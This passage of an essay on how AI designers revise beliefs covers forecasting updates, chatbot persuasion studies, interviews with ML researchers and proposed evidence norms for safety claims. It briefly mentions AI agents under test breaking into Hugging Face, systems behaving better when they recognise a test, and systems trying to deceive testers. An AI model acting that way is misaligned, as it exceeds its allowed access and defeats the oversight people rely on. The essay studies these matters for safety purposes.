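Other researchers have tried to make unwelcome evidence less threatening. In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about something they value, such as their family, before they read the evidence. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that this made people judge evidence about capital punishment more fairly. Later results are weaker. Tracy Epton and colleagues (2015) combined studies of health warnings and found that self-affirmation made people slightly more willing to accept the message, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. In politics, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues reported in 2022 that several teams working separately had found little effect on attitudes, factual beliefs or hostility to the other party.

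Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of the line of retreat, the crisis of faith, the question about true rejections, double crux or Galef's exercises as she teaches them. The 2009 post *That Crisis thing seems pretty useful* recommended the crisis of faith as a technique that "seems like it ought to be useful in the real world", and the evidence has hardly improved since. CFAR surveyed participants before its workshops and again a year later. Participants reported several improvements, but the survey had no control group and could not separate the effects of different techniques.

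The methods may work despite the lack of trials. Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem, so it is true whether or not learning it helps anyone. Preparing a line of retreat takes Ruth only an evening. A crisis of faith is more demanding and could mislead her, so it needs better evidence than it has.

### Small steps or a full stop

The outside team finds several harmful plans that the overseer approves, and Ruth lowers her confidence to 55%, as she said she would. She could now go back to work a little less confident, or stop and reconsider the whole project.

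Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the intelligence tournament, and found that the most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. Less accurate forecasters tended to repeat their first estimate, or to change it rarely and by a lot. Bayes' rule implies a similar pattern of frequent, small changes when the evidence arrives in small pieces.

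Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong way to treat a broken foundation. In his essay about the 2001 plan, also on Read the Sequences, he says that when he dropped his assumption that AI could not be dangerous, he should have halted, stopped relying on any belief built on it, and tried to work everything out again. He calls this "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire". He thinks people have an instinct to preserve their existing plans, which saves them from constantly changing course, and another to preserve any position they have defended in public.

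The two kinds of advice conflict less than they seem to. Suppose Ruth has drawn five conclusions from her belief that the overseer is reliable, for example that she can safely train a larger version. Each is 90% likely to be right if the overseer is reliable and 30% likely if it isn't. While she is 95% sure of the overseer, she should be 87% sure of each conclusion. If new evidence lowers her confidence in the overseer to 20%, she should be only 42% sure of each:

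before: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

after: 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.42

All five conclusions lose their support at once, even without new evidence about each one. If Ruth changes her mind about the overseer but waits for separate evidence on the rest, she will keep relying on unsupported conclusions. A full stop is a crude way to make sure she re-examines them. Tournament forecasters seldom needed one, because most of their questions did not depend on one shared assumption.

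Yudkowsky's advice is hard to follow because it requires Ruth to know that her foundation is broken. He admits in *Crisis of Faith* that once a person knows a belief is an error, the difficult part is over. A designer who stops completely after every bad result will never finish anything, and may throw away sound work. At 55%, Ruth doesn't know that her foundation is broken, but she has good reason to list what depends on it before she trains anything larger.

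Ruth can also keep a record of her revisions. If she is weighing the evidence properly, she shouldn't be able to guess whether the next one will be up or down. If each is equally likely to go either way, five in a row will go the same way only one time in 16. After a run like that, she should suspect that she has been moving too slowly, and consider making the rest of the change at once.

Forecasts of AI progress show how hard it is to learn from one's errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argued that forecasters as a group should not change their views much after overshooting in 2025. By October 2026, forecasts had mostly proved too low, so anyone who had become much more cautious after 2025 would have done worse. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress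 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Critics had accused Todd of believing the hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but his figures for the end of 2026 also proved too low.

### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, has revised its views in public in both directions. In April 2025 it published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had been recording their forecasts for years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which they thought AGI was 50% likely, meaning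 AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had postponed the end of the world. Some of them had compared 2027, the year the group once thought most likely, with the new 50% dates. The most likely year and the 50% date are different measures, and both men's 50% dates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. A 50% date should also move later as time passes without AGI. If somebody thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, their 50% date is five years away. If a year goes by without it, that date moves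 six months later.

But AI Futures Project had also changed its mind. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explained that a new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous forecast. Most of the change came from a better account of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence. Kokotajlo noticed that the model clashed with his intuition that full automation could not be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

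In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the AGI dates about 18 months earlier, because AI systems had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected. After Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the standard he thought an AI must meet to automate coding, from managing tasks that take a person three years to managing tasks that take one year. That may have been a fair judgment, but critics rightly question this sort of adjustment when a designer makes it after seeing a result.

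In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later they changed their minds substantially. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

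All the authors now think AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

A single surprise can justify a change of this size. Suppose the authors had given a 10% chance that their model was badly wrong and that some faster model was right, and that the faster one gave a 40% chance of such a speed-up. The odds in favour of the faster model become:

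1/9 × 40/4 ≈ 1.1

Their confidence in it rises from 10% to about 53%. This increase depends on METR's rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The authors also made several simple extrapolations from other data, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They said they had published in a hurry, the modelling might contain errors, and they could not say firmly why the old model had failed.

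They kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, alongside the simple extrapolations. This was not a full stop in Yudkowsky's sense. If the model is wrong in some more basic way, this change would not have corrected it.

The authors want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. Early dates make that case more urgent, so a hostile reader might suspect their motives. But they also published the later dates in the winter, even though doing so didn't help their case and drew mocking headlines.

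We can roughly check their record in the same way that Ruth could check her own. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, then later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. The group's dates have since moved earlier three times. That makes 11 moves with only two changes of direction. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, there would be two or fewer changes about 5% of the time. The passing of time explains part of the run of later dates, and the evidence may have come in waves. But the pattern also fits forecasters who moved in the right direction each time, but not far enough.

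## What persuades AI researchers when the argument comes from someone else?

Ruth already had doubts about her overseer before she tried any of those methods. A designer without such doubts will have to hear the objection from a critic. Nobody has run a good experiment on how a critic can best persuade such a designer. But since 2024, researchers have used AI chatbots to test how far a conversation can change a belief that someone is attached to, and the beliefs changed more than many psychologists expected.

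### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied believers in conspiracy theories, who are supposed to be almost impossible to persuade. Each participant described a theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then argued against that particular evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

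In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points further among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points further. Two months later, the effect had not faded among the first experiment's participants.

These figures predate a correction to the data. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset and that the published analysis did not screen participants as the paper described. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, covering 2,044 people, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced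 the results in two independent experiments.

The facts seem to matter more than the novelty of arguing with a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was a human. Rand also helped test chatbots that argued for political candidates, and those told not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Rand said such results contradict the view that motivated reasoning makes people ignore facts that threaten their identity.

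They do contradict the extreme version of that view, but not Kunda's, because she thought people sometimes accept an unwelcome conclusion if the case for it is strong enough. Attachment also seems to have mattered in the conspiracy experiments. Among people who rated their theory as most important to their view of the world, belief fell by only about 6 points, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 11.

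If a designer is 90% confident that his design is safe, a reduction of 20% would lower his confidence to 72%, and a reduction of 6 points would lower it to 84%. Either would be a real change of mind, but he would still think the design was probably safe.

### Open and covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

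This doesn't prove that people are easier to persuade when they know someone is trying, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, which may have happened rarely, while the open one had a whole conversation about it. But the result suggests that a critic will achieve little by dropping hints for two months, and that he needs the designer to sit down and discuss the objection. The head of a busy laboratory can decline that conversation, whereas people who join an experiment have already agreed to one.

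A persuasive critic isn't necessarily right, either. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Vanguard reports that the political chatbots' evidence was persuasive whether or not it was true. A technique that moves designers towards their critics' views would therefore work just as well for a mistaken critic.

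### Why a designer is a different case

None of these experiments tested a specialist defending her own work. Someone who believes that the government staged an attack has usually read about the theory, not spent ten years building it. GPT-4 Turbo could also draw on much published information that the believer had probably never seen, whereas a designer normally knows more about her design than her critic does. The facts that would settle their argument, about how the machine will behave once it is powerful, do not exist yet.

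A later experiment comes slightly closer. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes how Rand and others tested a chatbot on 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about two very recent events, the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot could counter the theories even though investigators still knew little. It asked people to examine their own reasoning and admitted when there was too little information for a conclusion. A critic of an AGI design could argue in the same way. But these participants had held their beliefs for only days or weeks and had no professional stake in them.

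### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates's interviews with 97 people in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, are the closest anyone has come to testing how AI researchers respond to arguments. Of the 97, 92 came from lists of submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often said that designers would choose an objective that avoided the problem, that testing would catch it before release, or that it would disappear in the normal course of development. LeCun and others have defended whole designs with similar arguments.

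Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. So argument apparently changed beliefs more often than plans, as it did in Yudkowsky's case in 2001.

The figures may overstate how easily researchers are persuaded. Researchers who agree to talk to a stranger about the future of AI are probably more open-minded than those who ignore the email. There was no control group, and some participants may have said only out of politeness that the conversation mattered. A "lasting effect" could also be tiny, or could mean that the arguments had seemed weaker than expected. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said they had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done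 so. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share of all 97 would be 25%.

Researchers who thought that AGI would eventually arrive were more likely to accept the arguments. Gates's team also had the impression that people were more willing to revise their forecasts if they had not thought about AGI before. AGI designers expect AGI to arrive, as 75% of the interviewees did, so in that respect they resemble the more receptive group. But designers have also thought about AGI for years, which may make them harder to persuade than most of the interviewees.

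Gates asked 55 people whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 showed some interest. Almost all 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Others thought somebody else was already dealing with the problem. A critic who offers a designer a well-defined problem to work on next gives him an easier way to give up a flawed design, which may help more than another argument.

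### The texts that researchers like

Critics often begin by sending a designer something to read. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns (2022) asked 28 randomly selected researchers who had written machine learning papers to rate several introductions to AI safety. They rated each one on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

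A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest. Gates's own talk about the interviews tied for second with a piece by Sam Bowman, another machine learning researcher. Texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, ranked lowest. Gates and Burns noted that those two are popular among effective altruists, a movement many people in AI safety belong to. Critics may therefore be choosing texts that persuade other critics. The machine learning researchers wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people in their own field. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

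Readers of the results noticed that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk and barely mention alignment, so there is less in them to reject. One commenter noted that an article on another subject could have won. The survey measured how much people liked a text, but a text they disliked might have changed their minds more. When Field later measured opinions before and after reading, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

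Another commenter suspected that the ratings reflected the authors' status, because the same sentence can sound deep from someone the reader respects and "speculative" from a stranger. The commenter suggested rerunning the survey with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status mattered, but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to do this.

### Colleagues or enemies

In a 2016 working paper, *On the Promotion Of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum argued that people who want safer AI had thought too much about rules and incentives and too little about what AI researchers want. Whether an outside rule succeeds may depend on how researchers feel about it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the published version lists ways to influence those feelings: choosing messengers whom researchers respect, presenting safe designs in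 a way that appeals to them, and encouraging a professional norm of building such designs. Baum relied on examples from other fields, such as environmental protection, because there had been so little research of this kind on AI.

Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's plan, warns against treating researchers as enemies. A researcher who is told that he is hastening the apocalypse will probably tell the critic to go away. He will also be more likely to dismiss a better version of the argument later, because he will think he has already heard it. A bad first conversation may therefore be worse than none. Hibbard's slowness to concede his error may be an example, although there are other explanations for it. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* goes further, arguing that enmity between the two sides leads to conflict, which could itself lead to catastrophe.

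Other writers think critics are too polite. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* on AGI argues by analogy with parents, who denounce anyone who threatens their children. It claims that if critics stay friendly with the people they say are causing the threat, audiences will conclude that the threat isn't real. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* more mildly advises critics to state the danger plainly and without embarrassment, because listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of their own opinions.

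A critic can follow both the milder advice and Byrnes's by saying plainly that a design could kill people while treating its designer as a colleague. Stigma is harder to reconcile with persuasion. It might drive people out of AGI companies, or put students off joining them, without changing anyone's view of a particular design. But it also makes mistakes harder to admit, because a designer whom critics have called a threat to children would be accepting that description of himself if he conceded a technical flaw. Baum included stigma among his methods, though he meant stigma against harmful AI rather than against everyone who builds it. None of these writers has tested the advice, so a critic has to choose between the approaches mostly on plausibility.

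### Social reward

In 2022, a former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory argued on the web forum LessWrong that critics were wrong to rely on argument. Mentioning the risks of AGI there was a faux pas, even over lunch, because it distracted people, implied that their work was harmful and marked the speaker as a member of an unfashionable group. The researcher thought that most engineers take their moral views about work from what colleagues reward and punish. The field had come to accept responsibility for fairness in this way, but not yet for controlling very capable machines.

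This is one person's experience, and it seems to conflict with Gates's interviews, in which about half of the researchers said that a conversation had affected them for months. The two may be compatible, because Gates spoke to people away from their colleagues. It would also make sense that only a small number then did something new at work, where colleagues would notice.

If the writer is right, critics might do better to win over a few widely respected researchers than to improve their arguments. That is not very reassuring. A researcher who starts to worry because eminent people worry has some evidence, but it is only as good as their judgment, and he would stop worrying for the same reason if they did.

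### Treating scepticism as a fault

Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) surveys the reasons people give for doubting that advanced AI is dangerous. He compares this doubt to other kinds of scientific scepticism, considers its causes and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers.

One objection to comparing sceptics of AI risk with people who deny climate change is that it assumes the sceptics are wrong. Climate deniers dispute an enormous record of measurements, while a person who doubts that a future machine will escape human control disputes a prediction about something nobody has built. The sceptics could in turn compare people who worry about AI with people who predicted earlier technological disasters that never came. If the sceptics are right, a successful campaign against scepticism would make researchers' beliefs less accurate and discourage them from raising the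 objections that critics most need to hear.

### Demonstrations and incidents

The readers in Gates and Burns's survey asked for empirical evidence, and Bengio changed his plans after using ChatGPT rather than after reading Russell's book. They had good reason to give a demonstration more weight than an argument. A clever critic can often construct a plausible objection to a perfectly good design. Suppose he could do it for 80% of flawed designs and 50% of safe ones, while a test that catches a prototype doing serious harm would turn up for 60% of flawed designs and 5% of safe ones. A designer who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of her design should end at:

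after the objection: 9 × 50/80 ≈ 5.6

after the demonstration: 9 × 5/60 = 0.75

Her confidence falls from 90% to 85% if she hears the argument, and from 90% to 43% if she sees the demonstration. She can respond this differently to the two without being stubborn.

In July 2026 the field got an unplanned demonstration when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The break-in also helped make Bengio more pessimistic again.

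Everyone here took the incident seriously, but it doesn't seem to have changed anyone's position. Bengio was already worried about AI. OpenAI's phrase suggests a lesson to learn before building the next system, not a reason to stop. A defender of patching can say that people discovered the break-in, survived it and can now guard against another. A critic can reply, just as accurately, that the agents did something their makers did not want and failed to prevent.

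Even if the incident was strong evidence that such systems are hard to control, it could have left most of the disagreement in place. Suppose a designer gives a 10% chance that AI agents will become uncontrollable and a critic gives 90%. They agree that a break-in of this kind was twice as likely if the critic is right. The designer should move to 18% and the critic to 95%, so the gap between them shrinks only from 80 percentage points to 77. If the designer had previously said that such a break-in was almost inconceivable in a well-run laboratory, she would have to treat it as much more than twice as likely if the critic is right, and move further.

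Nobody appears to have asked the same AI researchers for their views before and after July 2026, so we don't know how many quietly changed their minds. Public statements are a poor substitute, especially from a company facing a lawsuit, which has reason to be careful about what it concedes.

Critics would also be mistaken to rely on incidents to make their case. After a small incident, researchers can reply that engineers can fix the problem, and an incident large enough to rule out that reply might be irreversible. Deliberate demonstrations on weak, isolated systems are safer, but they will not reveal a flaw that appears only in powerful machines.

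### Agreeing on evidence instead

A medicines regulator requires a drug company to run a trial that outsiders can check, however confident the company is, instead of trying to persuade it that its drug may not work. Similar rules for AI would make a designer's beliefs matter less. METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety case are a step in this direction, since METR could judge the evidence inadequate whatever Anthropic's staff believed.

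*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research that claims to show an AI system is safe. Conferences, funders and laboratories would score papers against it on a three-level scale. One principle requires independent verification, and another requires researchers to keep a structured record of their uncertainties and quantify the remaining risk. The code also sets out four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can let others check their work without publishing dangerous details or trade secrets. It is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge the evidence for a safety claim, not to certify that a system is safe.

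Navaie first looked at how alignment researchers work now, in a pilot study of ten papers:

| What the paper contained | Share of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A discussion of remaining risks or limitations | 90% |
| Results for the worst case or under deliberate attack | 40% |
| Adequate disclosure of methods and materials | 10% |
| Complete reporting | 10% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0% |

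So researchers readily admit in general terms that they might be wrong, but none of these ten papers cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its own central claim. This is weak evidence, because Navaie scored all the papers alone and ten is a very small sample. With none out of ten, the true share could still be as high as 28%. Requiring such a citation is also rather harsh on papers that report new results, because other researchers have seldom had time to replicate them. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and two people scoring each one.

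Agreeing on a standard before the results arrive would prevent some arguments altogether. Suppose a designer and a critic agree that a system must fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, and it then completes 1,000 attempts without failing. The designer may feel that the matter is settled. But a system that fails exactly once in 1,000 attempts on average would get through that test 37% of the time:

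0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so they could reasonably agree on 3,000 beforehand. For a limit of one failure in a million, they would need about three million. These figures hold only if the attempts resemble real use and the system does not behave better because it recognises a test. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and does not propose a numerical limit. The code instead asks for stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse.

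A designer could object that this favours the critic. Navaie wants reviewers to examine every claim of safety as though it were false, and says nothing equivalent about claims of danger. The reason is that a mistaken claim of safety could lead to an irreversible disaster. That justifies asking more of designers, but critics' work should still be checked. If a critic reports that a system tried to deceive its testers, others should be able to repeat the test.

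A laboratory that adopted the code alone would spend time on checks that its rivals skipped. That disadvantage would mostly disappear if the main conferences and funders required everyone to do the checks. Researchers who resented the rules might still comply only superficially, as Baum would expect. Navaie has included seven measures against this kind of gaming, but has so far tested the scoring only on already published papers, when nobody had a reason to game it.
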